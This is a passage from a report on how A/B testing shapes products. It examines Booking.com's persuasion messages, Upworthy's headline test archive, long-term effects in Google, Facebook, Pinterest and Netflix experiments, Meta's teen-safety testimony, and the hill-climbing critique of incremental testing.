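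*A legacy of persuasion* describes a process much like this. The new messages had to be hard to misunderstand and could not harm the business in the tests that introduced them. In effect, the investigation added a guardrail to the launch rule, which still included conversion. The team also studied trust and emotional responses and used the results to choose between wordings, but the account doesn't suggest that trust became a launch metric.

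The investigation changed who controlled the messages. The CMA had asked about scarcity claims, but the team reviewed every persuasion message on the site, put the replacements under central control and wrote guidelines for the rest of the company. Small teams then had less freedom to add another warning just because their own test had gone well. This changed the proposals and launch decisions in the experimentation loop, and it probably did more to keep messages from accumulating again than banning particular phrases could have.

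If a team's target stays the same after a ban, the team tends to move to the next-best option. Suppose four messages raise bookings by 3%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and a regulator bans the first two. A team that keeps testing will find the third, whether or not it has the same fault as the banned messages.

Something similar may have happened in Hungary. According to GVH's *The company continued its illegal commercial practices* (2024), Booking.com had reduced its use of urgent messages after the 2020 decision, but until February 2024 it still used phrases that broke the ban, such as "Similar cannot be booked". GVH had also objected that customers paid extra for "free" cancellation. The company kept the slogan until April 2024 and instead removed the cheaper, non-cancellable offers for Hungarian customers. GVH fined it another 382.5 million forints. Booking.com gave up its right to appeal without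 admitting the infringements, changed the practices and restored the cheaper offers.

GVH doesn't say whether experiments played any part in this. Lawyers or managers could have chosen the phrases and withdrawn the cheaper rooms without a test. It is also unclear whether the phrases were new or had remained after the earlier cleanup.

Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act could let judges and authorities require a company to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumer behavior. Companies might respond by keeping fewer records, but in 2017 Booking.com's archive contained the hypothesis, results and final decision for every test it had run.

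## Upworthy: what thousands of headline tests rewarded

Booking.com and nearly every other company keep their test records private, so outsiders hear mostly about the versions that won. Upworthy's records are public. This American website repackaged videos and articles about social causes, and became known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hold back the point of a story so that people click to find out. At its peak it reached close to 90 million people a month, according to KPBS's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017). Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, later shared the site's test records with researchers, who published them. The records include both losing and winning headlines, and how many people clicked on each.

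*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 variants, an average of four or five per test. Upworthy showed these variants 538 million times and got 8.2 million clicks. The archive also includes 78,232 untested variants, some of them drafts that editors rejected.

### From 25 drafts to one headline

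Writers commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Editors picked a few and combined them with images into "packages". For each browser session, the site's software chose one package at random and displayed it on Upworthy's article pages, in a sidebar or at the bottom. The metric was the click rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of sessions that received the package, including sessions in which the visitor never scrolled far enough to see it. Upworthy ran only one test at a time site-wide, so its tests couldn't interact.

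There was no control headline. Editors watched the clicks come in and stopped when they felt they had seen enough, without calculating how many viewers they needed. Their screen had a column called "significance", but it wasn't a p-value. It compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages, using a formula that the engineers kept changing. An editor could then publish the winner, write new headlines and test again, or publish a headline that hadn't done best. (A later section covers software that makes this choice automatically.)

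One test compared four headlines for the same story. "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", which ran with a typo, had a click rate of 1.10%. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had 0.83%, and the worst headline had 0.66%.

Most Upworthy tests were too small to measure these gaps well. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used 3,603 of the archive's comparisons between two headlines and found a median of 3,178 views per headline. At a typical click rate of 1.39%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29 percentage points, or about a fifth of the click rate. The gap between 1.10% and 0.83% would be about one standard error. If an editor tested five equally good headlines with this many views each, the luckiest would on average appear 17% better than the typical one.

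### Negative words

Thousands of small tests together can reveal a pattern that no single test could. Robertson and colleagues studied whether negative words attract clicks. They wrote their paper as a registered report, so the journal reviewed their hypotheses and methods before the researchers saw the main data, which kept them from searching for whichever kind of word happened to do well.

The analysis started with 22,743 tests and kept the 12,448 that compared at least two different headlines. These tests included about 53,700 headlines, with 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. The analysis used a standard dictionary to identify positive and negative words, then a regression to relate the share of each in a headline to its click rate, controlling for the headline's length, its complexity and how long Upworthy had been running when the story appeared.

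In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. To detect that difference in a single test with 80% power, Upworthy would have needed about 2.1 million views per headline.

Other features had effects of similar size or larger. The table gives the approximate change in the odds of a click when a feature increases by one standard deviation. (At click rates this low, odds and rates change by almost the same percentage.)

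| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Length | +4.1% |
| Share of negative words | +1.5% |
| Share of positive words | −0.8% |
| Words for sadness | +0.7% |
| Words for anger | No clear effect |
| Words for fear | −0.7% |
| Words for joy | −0.9% |
| Moral language | −2.4% |

Robertson and colleagues expected anger and fear to attract clicks, but neither did, so "negative" is too broad a description of what readers responded to. The results for positive and negative words held up when the researchers used two other dictionaries and when they removed tests that varied the image. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two teams submitted almost identical findings to the journal in the same week and then merged their papers. Both teams used the same data, so their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one team's choice of methods.

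Upworthy randomized which headline a visitor saw, not the individual words in it. A writer who put "awful" in a headline probably changed the rest of the sentence too, and the regression adjusts for only a few such differences. The dictionary is also crude. The second most common word it counted as positive in Upworthy's chatty headlines was "pretty", which must often have meant "fairly". The 2.3% is therefore a good estimate of how much better the more negative headlines did, but a weaker estimate of the effect of adding one negative word.

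### Do the findings carry over?

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* also found that headlines got more clicks when they were longer or used negative emotion words. In a summary of the paper's results from 24,333 pairs of headlines, Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, reports that "I", "she" and "they" were associated with more clicks and "we" with fewer.

The curiosity gap, Upworthy's trademark, was less reliable. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier laboratory and field results on headlines that withhold information. Such headlines did significantly worse than plain summaries in three, better in two, and the other four were inconclusive. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that both too little and too much information put readers off. They analyzed 8,977 tests, scoring headlines by how concrete their words are, on a scale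 where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62.

A more concrete headline did better when all the headlines in a test were very vague (a predicted click rate of 0.91% against 0.86%), but a vaguer one did better when all were very concrete (1.17% against 1.06%). A rule such as "leave out the subject" would therefore help some headlines and hurt others. The study doesn't show whether other audiences have the same preferences, since everyone in it had come to a site famous for vague headlines.

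The effects may not last either. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) grouped Upworthy's headlines into 50 clusters of similar meaning. They measured the difference in clicks between two clusters in early 2014, then tried to predict it for other months by using other comparisons to estimate how effects changed over time. Predictions from the more flexible of their two methods closely followed the measured differences for one pair of clusters (a correlation of 0.97) but moved in the opposite direction for another (−0.87). Two pairs are too few to show how often such predictions fail. But a typical cluster's click rate also shifted by about 15% from one month to the next, over six times the effect of a negative word.

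### A fault in the randomization

In 2023 a researcher noticed that some tests in the archive had shown one headline far more often than another, which should rarely happen with random assignment. Matias and his colleagues traced the problem to tests run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They reported in a correction that it may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive.

Their best guess is that the site's cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, saved a page with one headline and showed it to everyone until the copy expired, then did the same with another headline. Different headlines would then have gone to people visiting at different times, who could be different kinds of people. Upworthy's staff recalled that a popular article about a celebrity could temporarily fill the site with that celebrity's fans. A headline might therefore have won because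 of who was visiting when the cache showed it.

This problem could ruin a single test, but it does much less damage to an average over thousands, because nothing about the cache would favor negative headlines. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* also reports nearly identical results without them. Matias advises researchers not to use the suspect tests to study cause and effect, though the headlines are still a good record of what Upworthy published.

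The editors didn't know about the fault. For more than six months, they may have chosen winners based partly on the time of day. That period included November 2013, when the site had 80 million visitors.

### Did testing change the house style?

At Google or Bing, a winning change becomes part of the product, and the next test starts from there. At Upworthy, a winning headline applied to only one story, and the next story began with 25 new drafts. The wordings readers preferred could become more common only if writers learned from the winners and wrote more headlines like them. Readers could therefore click more on some wordings within a test without testing gradually changing how Upworthy wrote.

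Writers would have had trouble learning from individual tests that negative words raise clicks. If two headlines each got 3,178 views and differed only by one negative word that raises clicks by 2.3%, the negative one would have the higher click rate only about 54% of the time. Even if the headlines' true click rates were 1.17% and 1.06%, a larger difference, the better one would win only about two tests out of three. Writers could still have learned from the occasional headline that won by a wide margin, or from seeing which kinds of headline won over many months.

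Some evidence suggests that Upworthy's headline style came before the thousands of tests, which may mostly have refined it. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias describe one of the founders' earliest successes with the style, a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" that drew 17 million views after the founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

Upworthy's writers could also have gotten more clicks with more negative and, often, vaguer headlines. Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in the tested headlines, at 2.8% and 2.6% of all words. In about 51% of the tests that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias analyzed, the headlines were concrete enough that a vaguer one would have done better, while in only about 9% were they so vague that a more concrete one would have helped. If writers had steadily followed the clicks, these two percentages should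 be closer together. Perhaps the test results were too noisy for writers to learn from, or perhaps writers cared about other things, such as the site's uplifting mission.

Click rates fell over the period. In the regression by Robertson and colleagues, stories published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click. They suggest that the style worked best while it was new. That is plausible, but all the headlines in a test share a publication date, so this result comes from comparing different tests, and headlines were randomized only within each test. Changes in the audience or the page layout could have contributed.

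If readers did tire of the style, tests could also have pushed Upworthy away from it. Duarte's *We're becoming immune to clickbait* reports that Upworthy curator Adam Mordecai said headlines that describe the content were starting to beat curiosity-gap headlines. But Fortune (2015) reports that Upworthy dropped the old style because copycat sites had flooded social media with it. Both explanations could be true, since imitation would make readers tire of the style faster.

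Outside Upworthy, the evidence that headlines changed is stronger than the evidence that testing changed them. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) examined about 40 million headlines published over two decades by English-language outlets. According to a press release from idw, a German science news service, headlines became longer, more negative and more like clickbait at both high- and low-quality outlets. Upworthy's readers also clicked more on longer and more negative headlines, which fits the idea that publishers adopted what drew clicks. But the release lists cheaper production, a general change in style and stronger competition as possible reasons. Researchers could isolate the effect of testing by comparing how headlines changed after some outlets began testing with how they changed at similar outlets that didn't.

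The archive would allow a more direct check, because it contains dated drafts, tested headlines and a record of which ones the editors chose. If testing changed the style, each month's new drafts should resemble the previous month's winners more than its losers. The studies described here measured what readers clicked on rather than how the writers responded.

### What a click leaves out

A click shows that a headline made someone curious, and it counts the same whether the person reads to the end or leaves after three seconds. The archive has no reading times or share counts for individual variants. It does include the average length of visits to the whole site each day, but that average can't show which headlines disappointed people.

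The only related figure comes from smartocto, a company that sells headline testing to newsrooms. In its research, winning headlines got 19.3% more clicks on average and did slightly better on loyalty, which most newsrooms measure as the share of readers still engaged after ten seconds. If this is right, the extra readers were no more likely than the others to leave within ten seconds. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, and some of the 19.3% may be due to chance, since a lucky headline is more likely to be picked as the winner. Ten seconds is also too short for most readers to judge whether an article delivers what its headline promised.

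Shares may have mattered more to Upworthy than clicks, because many of its readers arrived through links that friends had posted on social media. The tests measured only whether people already on the site clicked on another story. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, while people share partly to show others who they are. Earlier research had linked fear and anger to sharing, but at Upworthy, words for fear reduced clicks and words for anger had no clear effect on them. A headline that won on clicks could therefore have been shared less on Facebook than one it beat.

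The financial writer Felix Salmon raised a different problem while Upworthy was still far ahead of its competitors. He argued that its headlines misled Facebook about which stories users wanted to read, and that the advantage was bound to disappear. On his view, clicks were a misleading guide for Facebook's ranking system as well as for Upworthy's editors. He offered no measurements, but later events partly fit his prediction. In March 2015, Upworthy co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for the site's influence and promised to change. Fortune quotes him as saying, "We sort of unleashed a monster." That July, Upworthy announced a new editorial approach under an editor hired from the *New York Times*, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer headlines in the style Upworthy had made famous.

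## Netflix, Google ads and Facebook notifications: effects that short tests miss

Upworthy's tests counted immediate clicks, so they could not have shown readers growing tired of its headlines over a year. Most companies test for longer, but usually for two weeks or less. The experts at the workshop that led to Sigerson and colleagues' paper all agreed that their companies care most about quarterly or yearly results. Experiments that long would be impractical, so the companies extrapolate from short ones.

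A two-week result can mislead in several ways. People may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. When the image-sharing site Pinterest tested badges that alert people to something new in the app, its daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A redesign can do worse at first than it will later, because people need time to get used to it. Users also learn what deserves their attention, so someone who has clicked on several useless ads may ignore the next one. Fatigue can also build up, as when an extra daily notification brings people back to an app until they turn notifications off.

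The slowest harm to appear is people leaving. If monthly subscriptions renew on evenly spread dates, fewer than half of subscribers (14/30) face a renewal decision during a two-week test. On a free service, people may gradually stop coming without ever deciding to leave. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results in an experiment, users first worked harder at rephrasing their queries, then gradually came back less often. This supports Bing's choice of sessions per user as a target, if a test runs long enough for people to lose confidence in the results.

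Most of these effects change the size of a result rather than its direction. The workshop participants considered complete reversals rare, except for changes to content quality, some pricing changes, and games that push players to spend more. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, though a gain that faded to nothing wouldn't count under that definition. The available long tests are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop a test early if its effect is very large, especially if it is clearly bad.

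### How Google measured ad blindness

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied the way people's response to search ads changes over months. Users develop "ads blindness" when they become less inclined to click on ads, and "ads sightedness" when they become more inclined to click.

Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Suppose Google shows one group of users more ads for three months. Ad clicks immediately rise by 15% because there are more ads to click on. By the end, the difference has fallen to 9%. Users may have learned to ignore ads, but Christmas shopping or a change elsewhere in Google's systems could also have altered the immediate effect. The learned effect is usually much smaller than the immediate one, and the Google team found it basically impossible to correct for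 these other changes with a statistical model.

The team first tried ending the treatment and showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from what they had experienced earlier. This is an A/A test, but here a difference is the effect the team wants to measure rather than a sign of a fault. The drawback is that the team can measure this effect only after the treatment ends.

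The second solution gives an answer every day. Google keeps one group of cookies on the changed ads for months. Each day it also draws a fresh group from a large pool of cookies that normally see the usual ads, and shows that group the changed ads for one day. With invented figures, a day near the end of the study might look like this:

| Group | Ads before that day | Ads on that day | Ad clicks per 1,000 searches |
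|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual number | Usual number | 100 |
| Fresh group | Usual number | More | 115 |
| Long-term group | More, for three months | More | 109 |

Suppose the control group makes 100 clicks, a group newly shown extra ads makes 115, and a group that has seen the extra ads for a long time makes 109. The immediate effect of the extra ads is 115 − 100 = +15 clicks, and the learned effect is 109 − 115 = −6. An ordinary test would show only the total, +9. If Christmas shopping makes the extra ads more attractive, clicks rise in both groups that see them, so comparing those two groups still isolates the learned effect.

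Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly an exponential curve, and the speed was about the same for all ten. If L is the eventual change and h the time it takes to get halfway there, then

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The workshop participants gave a half-life of about a month for a related effect, that of ranking changes on a social network's daily users. If that effect follows the same curve, a two-week test would measure 28% of the eventual change on its last day and an average of about 15% over the whole test. A three-month test would measure 88% by the end.

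*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the research paper on the same work, reports that blindness and sightedness both depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. People became more willing to click if those ads had been relevant to the search and led to good pages. Google can measure both qualities during a short test, so the team used them to predict long-term effects and built the predictions into an OEC for ads. Each data point took about three months to collect, so the team had very few. They also found it much harder to predict the effects of changes to page design.

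In 2011, Google altered the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and his co-authors say that this was good for users and the business, and that short tests can wrongly suggest that more ads always bring in more money.

They worked in the ads group whose decisions they describe, and their post gives no revenue figures. Their method also depends on people who keep the same cookie for months, and these people may not represent other users. They reply that an unrepresentative sample wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the learned effect. That relationship is good evidence that the learning is real, though people who delete their cookies might still learn more or less than people who keep them.

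Even a test of a few months can be too short. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which some effects of the number of ads were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A 2025 analysis estimated the long-term effects from ordinary usage data, without random assignment. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

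### Facebook's quieter app

In a test that ran for more than a year, Facebook filtered notifications so that people received only relevant ones, according to Sigerson and colleagues' summary of a 2022 company post. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. If Facebook had decided after two weeks based on time spent, it would have dropped the change.

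The summary gives no percentages, so it is unclear how Facebook's initial loss of use compared with the later gain. Facebook also reported its own results and could choose which experiment to publicize.

Other results from the company support this, but they are hard to interpret. Meta (2022) says that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, after it began favoring those that would change what people did over those with the highest predicted click rate. Suppose one user has a 90% chance of opening the app with a notification and 88% without, while another has a 30% chance with it and 10% without. The first is more likely to click, but the notification raises that user's chance of opening the app by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second.

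Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a more varied mix of notifications reduced the number sent and raised engagement rates. Sending fewer notifications can by itself raise the rate. If 100 notifications get 10 clicks and Instagram drops the 40 weakest, which got only one click between them, the click rate rises from 10% to 15% while total clicks fall from 10 to 9.

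Pinterest built the cost of fatigue directly into its notification system. As Yan, in *Push Notifications*, explains, it randomly assigned people different weekly limits on notifications and recorded who unsubscribed. It then scored each limit v by the activity it expected from a user:

value(v) = p(v) × U + (1 − p(v)) × A(v)

where p(v) is the chance of unsubscribing, U the expected activity of someone who has unsubscribed, and A(v) that of someone who hasn't. For example, suppose that people who stay subscribed use the site on 2.0 days a week with three notifications and 2.1 days with seven, while those who unsubscribe use it on 0.8 days. If 1% unsubscribe with three notifications and 10% with seven, the values are 1.99 and 1.97 days. Seven looks better until the unsubscribers become less active. Pinterest measured that activity in the fifth week, because by then it had settled down.

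The new system sent 6% to 24% fewer notifications, and measures of engagement with the site rose by 1% to 3%. It sent fewer e-mails to very active users but more to occasional users, who then came back more often.

Sigerson and colleagues list other changes whose early and late results differ:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals from some users' ranking | Posts displayed up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity after two years |
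| YouTube ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout after three months |

In the Facebook case, the most important signals limited clickbait and sites that exist mainly to display ads. A one-month test of activity would have favored removing these signals, but Facebook kept a random group of users without them for two years and found the opposite. Two cases are too few to estimate how often long-term results reverse short-term ones, and participants considered content quality one of the areas where reversals are most common.

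### Netflix: predicting two months from two weeks

Netflix can't easily judge its tests by whether people keep subscribing. Suppose 2% of a service's subscribers cancel each month, and a better recommendation algorithm reduces this to 1.98%. A test would need about 7.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and those people would need time to decide whether to cancel. Companies therefore use proxy metrics, such as viewing in the first two weeks, which they can measure quickly in place of slower ones.

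A surrogate index turns one or more proxies into a prediction of the long-term result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple version at Netflix. For each member i, they predicted the average of a daily measure over 63 days from its values on the first 14:

μ̂ᵢ = β₀ + β₁Yᵢ₁ + β₂Yᵢ₂ + … + β₁₄Yᵢ₁₄

Here Yᵢ₁ is the measure on the first day, Yᵢ₂ on the second, and so on. The weights β come from older data covering all 63 days, either from the same members before the test or from a similar test. The estimated long-term effect is the treatment group's average prediction minus the control group's.

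The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the change affects the long-term result only through the early measures. Suppose that in the first two weeks a new algorithm shows people the films they would enjoy most. Viewing rises, so the index predicts a lasting gain. But if people have just watched the best films sooner, viewing will fall later, and the first 14 days of data won't show this. The index also assumes that early and late behavior are related in the same way in the new test as in the older data, and that this relationship doesn't just reflect differences between people. Busy people, for example, may watch little in both periods whatever Netflix does.

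Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions with direct measurements in 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups in total. The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion (significantly better, significantly worse or neither) in about 95% of cases.

This sounds better than it is, because most treatments had no significant effect by either method. Always answering "neither" would have matched the 63-day result about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were "neither", so the methods could agree in at most 92.5% of cases.

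Of the treatments the index would have selected for launch, 79% were also winners after 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the 63-day winners. For every 100 63-day winners, the index would have selected 65, plus about 17 treatments that weren't winners after 63 days. None of these non-winners was significantly harmful at that point.

Two-week tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the winners. By the paper's calculation, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up the loss, and switching from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones and that their gains can be added together.

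The check doesn't show that the index can predict cancellations. The index was predicting an average that included the first 14 days, so more than a fifth of the period had already been observed. The check also covered only one type of change, and its "long term" was only two months. At that point, Facebook's notification experiment still had most of a year to run.

### When a good proxy stops working

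A proxy can predict well for years and then fail when a company tries a new kind of change. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that notices that changes which make people more active on day 7 also make them more active on day 60. The proxy might fail if the company then starts sending a notification every seven days.

Suppose that in past tests each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with half a point more on day 60:

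| Change | Active on day 7 | Predicted for day 60 | Actual on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +1.0 points | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Faster loading | +0.6 points | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Notification on day 7 | +4.0 points | +2.0 | −0.1 |

The first two changes made the app better, so people returned on both day 7 and day 60. The notification also brought people back on day 7, but gave them no reason to return on day 60, and a few turned notifications off. The old data were correct, but they included no change that could raise the proxy without improving the app.

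The experimentation loop makes this failure more likely. A team that launches whatever raises day-7 use the most will choose the notification over the two real improvements, and will probably propose more changes like it. (The comparison of cases near the end of this report covers the long-run cost of a biased target in a formal model.)

Past experiments can also make a bad proxy look good. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, both its early and its late activity will be higher. Across many tests, the estimated early and late effects will then be correlated even if no change had any effect. One remedy is to split each test's users at random, as Netflix did to compare launch rules, and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

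Netflix used its past experiments to build a newer proxy, a weighted sum of several other metrics. It included this proxy in the launch rule it adopted after comparing rules on old tests, and Chou and colleagues (2025) report that the company had since calculated the proxy for 257 tests. Few companies could build one from experiments alone, because the method requires at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the sum. Workshop participants generally preferred simple proxies anyway. It was often hard to find a better proxy than an early version of the long-term metric itself, and managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved.

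*PROXIMA* (2026) describes a way to check a proxy that a company already uses. The method scores the proxy's reliability and looks for groups of users for whom it fails. For example, it could reveal that day-7 activity is a good guide for new users but a bad one for long-standing ones. Because the method relies on past experiments, it can't rule out a failure that only a new type of change would cause.

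### What the Meta trials revealed

Lawsuits over social media and teenagers have made some of Meta's internal decisions public. In August 2026, an executive and former employees testified in a case that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought against the company. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people, which Meta denied.

Much of the testimony concerned Take a Break, a reminder that Instagram introduced in 2021 for people who had been using the app for a long time. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, only 1.8% of teenagers used it at one point. They had to turn it on themselves, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Instagram's director of product design said the company knew this would mean fewer users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used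 it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told the jury the company had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its core metrics. (The title implies a figure of 0.2% rather than 1.8%. The two may refer to different dates or definitions.)

This is evidence that metrics decided a launch, but not necessarily that an A/B test did, since managers can also reject a proposal because of a forecast. Either way, the default mattered because it affects how many teenagers use the reminder. Suppose those who use it spend 5% less time on Instagram. If 1.8% of teenagers use it, their average time falls by only 0.09%, which would be hard to detect. If Instagram turns it on for everyone and 60% keep it, average time falls by 3%. Under a launch rule that counts lost time as harm, the reminder would pass as an option but fail as a default, and it would fail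 by a wider margin if it reduced use more.

Mosseri wrote around the time of the launch that more than 90% of people who used the reminder kept it on. That figure covers only people who had chosen to use it, so it is weak evidence of what other teenagers would do. To find out, Instagram could have turned the reminder on for a random group and followed them for a year. It might have found that people who take breaks keep using the app for longer, much as Facebook found with fewer notifications.

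Plaintiffs in a separate case made a similar claim about private accounts. According to a summary of their brief by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, they alleged that Meta's growth team had determined by 2020 that making accounts private by default would lead to a loss of 1.5 million. AllMind's summary of the brief describes this figure as monthly active teenagers. Neither summary says whether the number came from an experiment or a forecast.

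The plaintiffs also described a 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to Mediafax's *Meta, acuzată că a ascuns dovezi despre efectele nocive ale rețelelor sociale*, which relays a Reuters report. The plaintiffs claim that Meta ended the study because of these results, while Meta says the study had methodological problems. The study measured how people felt, which time spent can't show, but it concerned Facebook as a whole, not the launch of any one feature.

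Instagram turned on Take a Break by default for teenagers in late 2024. Mosseri told the court that the reminder had helped less than the company hoped and that he wished Instagram had fixed it sooner. A lawyer for the states pointed out that Meta had made the change only after they sued it in 2023.

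## Google's shades of blue and the charge that testing favors small steps

Longer tests help a company judge the changes it tries, but they don't help it find a much better product that it never tries or could reach only through changes that fail their tests. Designers have long made this complaint about A/B testing, and their usual example is Google's test of about forty shades of blue.

### What happened at Google

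Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, left after almost three years. In *Goodbye, Google* (2009), he confirmed that a team unable to decide between two blues was testing 41 shades. He had also recently debated whether a border should be 3, 4 or 5 pixels wide, and had to prove his case. He thought that data had become a crutch which kept Google from "making any daring design decisions", but admitted that he couldn't point to financial failure or a loss of users. Fortune's *Are Google’s nerds destroying design?* (2009) repeated both examples a day later.

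Bowman wrote while the test was still running, so he gives no result. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, which has a co-author from Google, says the test ran on the search results page and reports that Google's color changes were "substantially positive on user engagement". It adds that Google doesn't publish the results of individual changes.

People who retell the story often add that the winning blue earned Google another $200 million a year, a figure usually traced to remarks by a Google executive in 2014. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the measured gain, its margin of error, and whether Google retested the winner. Retesting matters because if 41 equally good shades each went to the same number of users, the top scorer would on average land about 2.2 standard errors above the typical shade by chance.

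A real gain from color is plausible, since Bing's color changes helped people complete tasks and raised its annual revenue in the United States by more than $10 million, about a tenth of what the longer ad headlines brought in. Bowman objected that such tests crowded out bolder design, whether or not they raised revenue.

Irene Au, Google's director of user experience, defended the company's "culture of experimentation" in TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*. The blue test covered a wide range of shades at once rather than moving in small steps, so Kohavi, Tang and Xu doubt that more color tests would gain much. Google may well have found the best blue for that page, but the test couldn't show whether a different page would have been better.

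### Two losing changes that win together

*Four pitfalls of hill climbing* (Said, 2016) describes the common criticism that A/B testing encourages short-sighted product development. Critics claim that a company which tests changes one at a time will stop at a local optimum, a version that no single small change improves, although a quite different version would be better. They also claim that testing shifts effort towards whatever a team can build and measure quickly.

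To see how a company can get stuck, suppose a shop's page has a menu of categories and a small search box. Designers propose removing the menu (change A) and enlarging the search box (change B). These invented figures show sales compared with the current page:

| | Small search box | Large search box |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | 0% (current page) | −1% |
| No menu | −1% | +3% |

People struggle to find products without the menu unless the search box is easy to see, but a page with both the menu and a large search box is cluttered.

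One team tests A, sees a loss and drops it, and another team does the same with B. Since neither change enters the baseline, nobody tests A on a page that already has B, where it would raise sales from 1% below the baseline to 3% above it. Larger tests don't help, because they only make the company more certain that each change loses on its own.

Overlapping tests might reveal the better version by accident. If a share p of users has the large search box while the shop tests removing the menu, the measured effect of removing it, in percent of current sales, is

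−1 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = −1 + 5p

This is positive once p exceeds 20%. If each change went to half the users, each would show a gain of 1.5% and the shop would launch both. If each went to 1% of users, each would show a loss of 0.95%. If the shop put all changes to the page in one layer, as Google's system would, no user would get both.

### Rugged landscapes

People who call this process hill climbing imagine every possible version of a product as a place on a map, with its OEC score as the height. In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model of such landscapes to study evolution. Applied to a product, the model treats it as N parts, each with two versions. Each part contributes a random number that depends on its own version and the versions of K other parts, and the height is the average of these contributions.

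If K is zero, the parts don't interact, and the landscape has a single peak that a company can reach by improving one part at a time. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged, with more peaks. At the maximum, K = N − 1, changing any part changes every contribution, so a version's height gives no clue to the heights of its neighbors. Each version has N neighbors that differ in one part, and it is a peak if it is the highest of these N + 1 versions. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of peaks is

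2ᴺ / (N + 1)

or about 93 for ten parts and 50,000 for twenty.

In 1997 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal used the model to study companies. Those that improved in small steps ended up on different peaks depending on where they began. They could escape a low peak with a long jump, changing many parts at once, but such jumps rarely succeeded from a high position.

Defenders of testing reply that a real product has thousands of parts, so it can nearly always be improved. The formula partly supports them, because the share of versions that are local optima shrinks as N grows. A team that still wins 8% of its tests, as Airbnb's search team did, also hasn't reached a local optimum. But in the most rugged landscape the number of local optima keeps growing with N, and a company that accepts only improvements must eventually reach one. Even while a product can still be improved, the improvements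 may lead to a low peak.

How much this matters depends on how strongly a product's parts interact. Microsoft's study found very few interactions, which suggests most of the landscape is smooth. The tests on the video platform, which all affected how people found videos, interacted much more. Dead ends are therefore more likely within a page layout or a recommendation system than across a whole product.

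*A/B Testing and Local Maxima* (2011) points out that while a team wonders whether its "Buy now" page is stuck at a local maximum, the company is probably testing the steps before and after it, which changes how customers respond to that page. A change that lost last year might win today, so old ideas are worth retesting. But those other tests may just as easily make a good combination worse.

### Does testing make companies timid?

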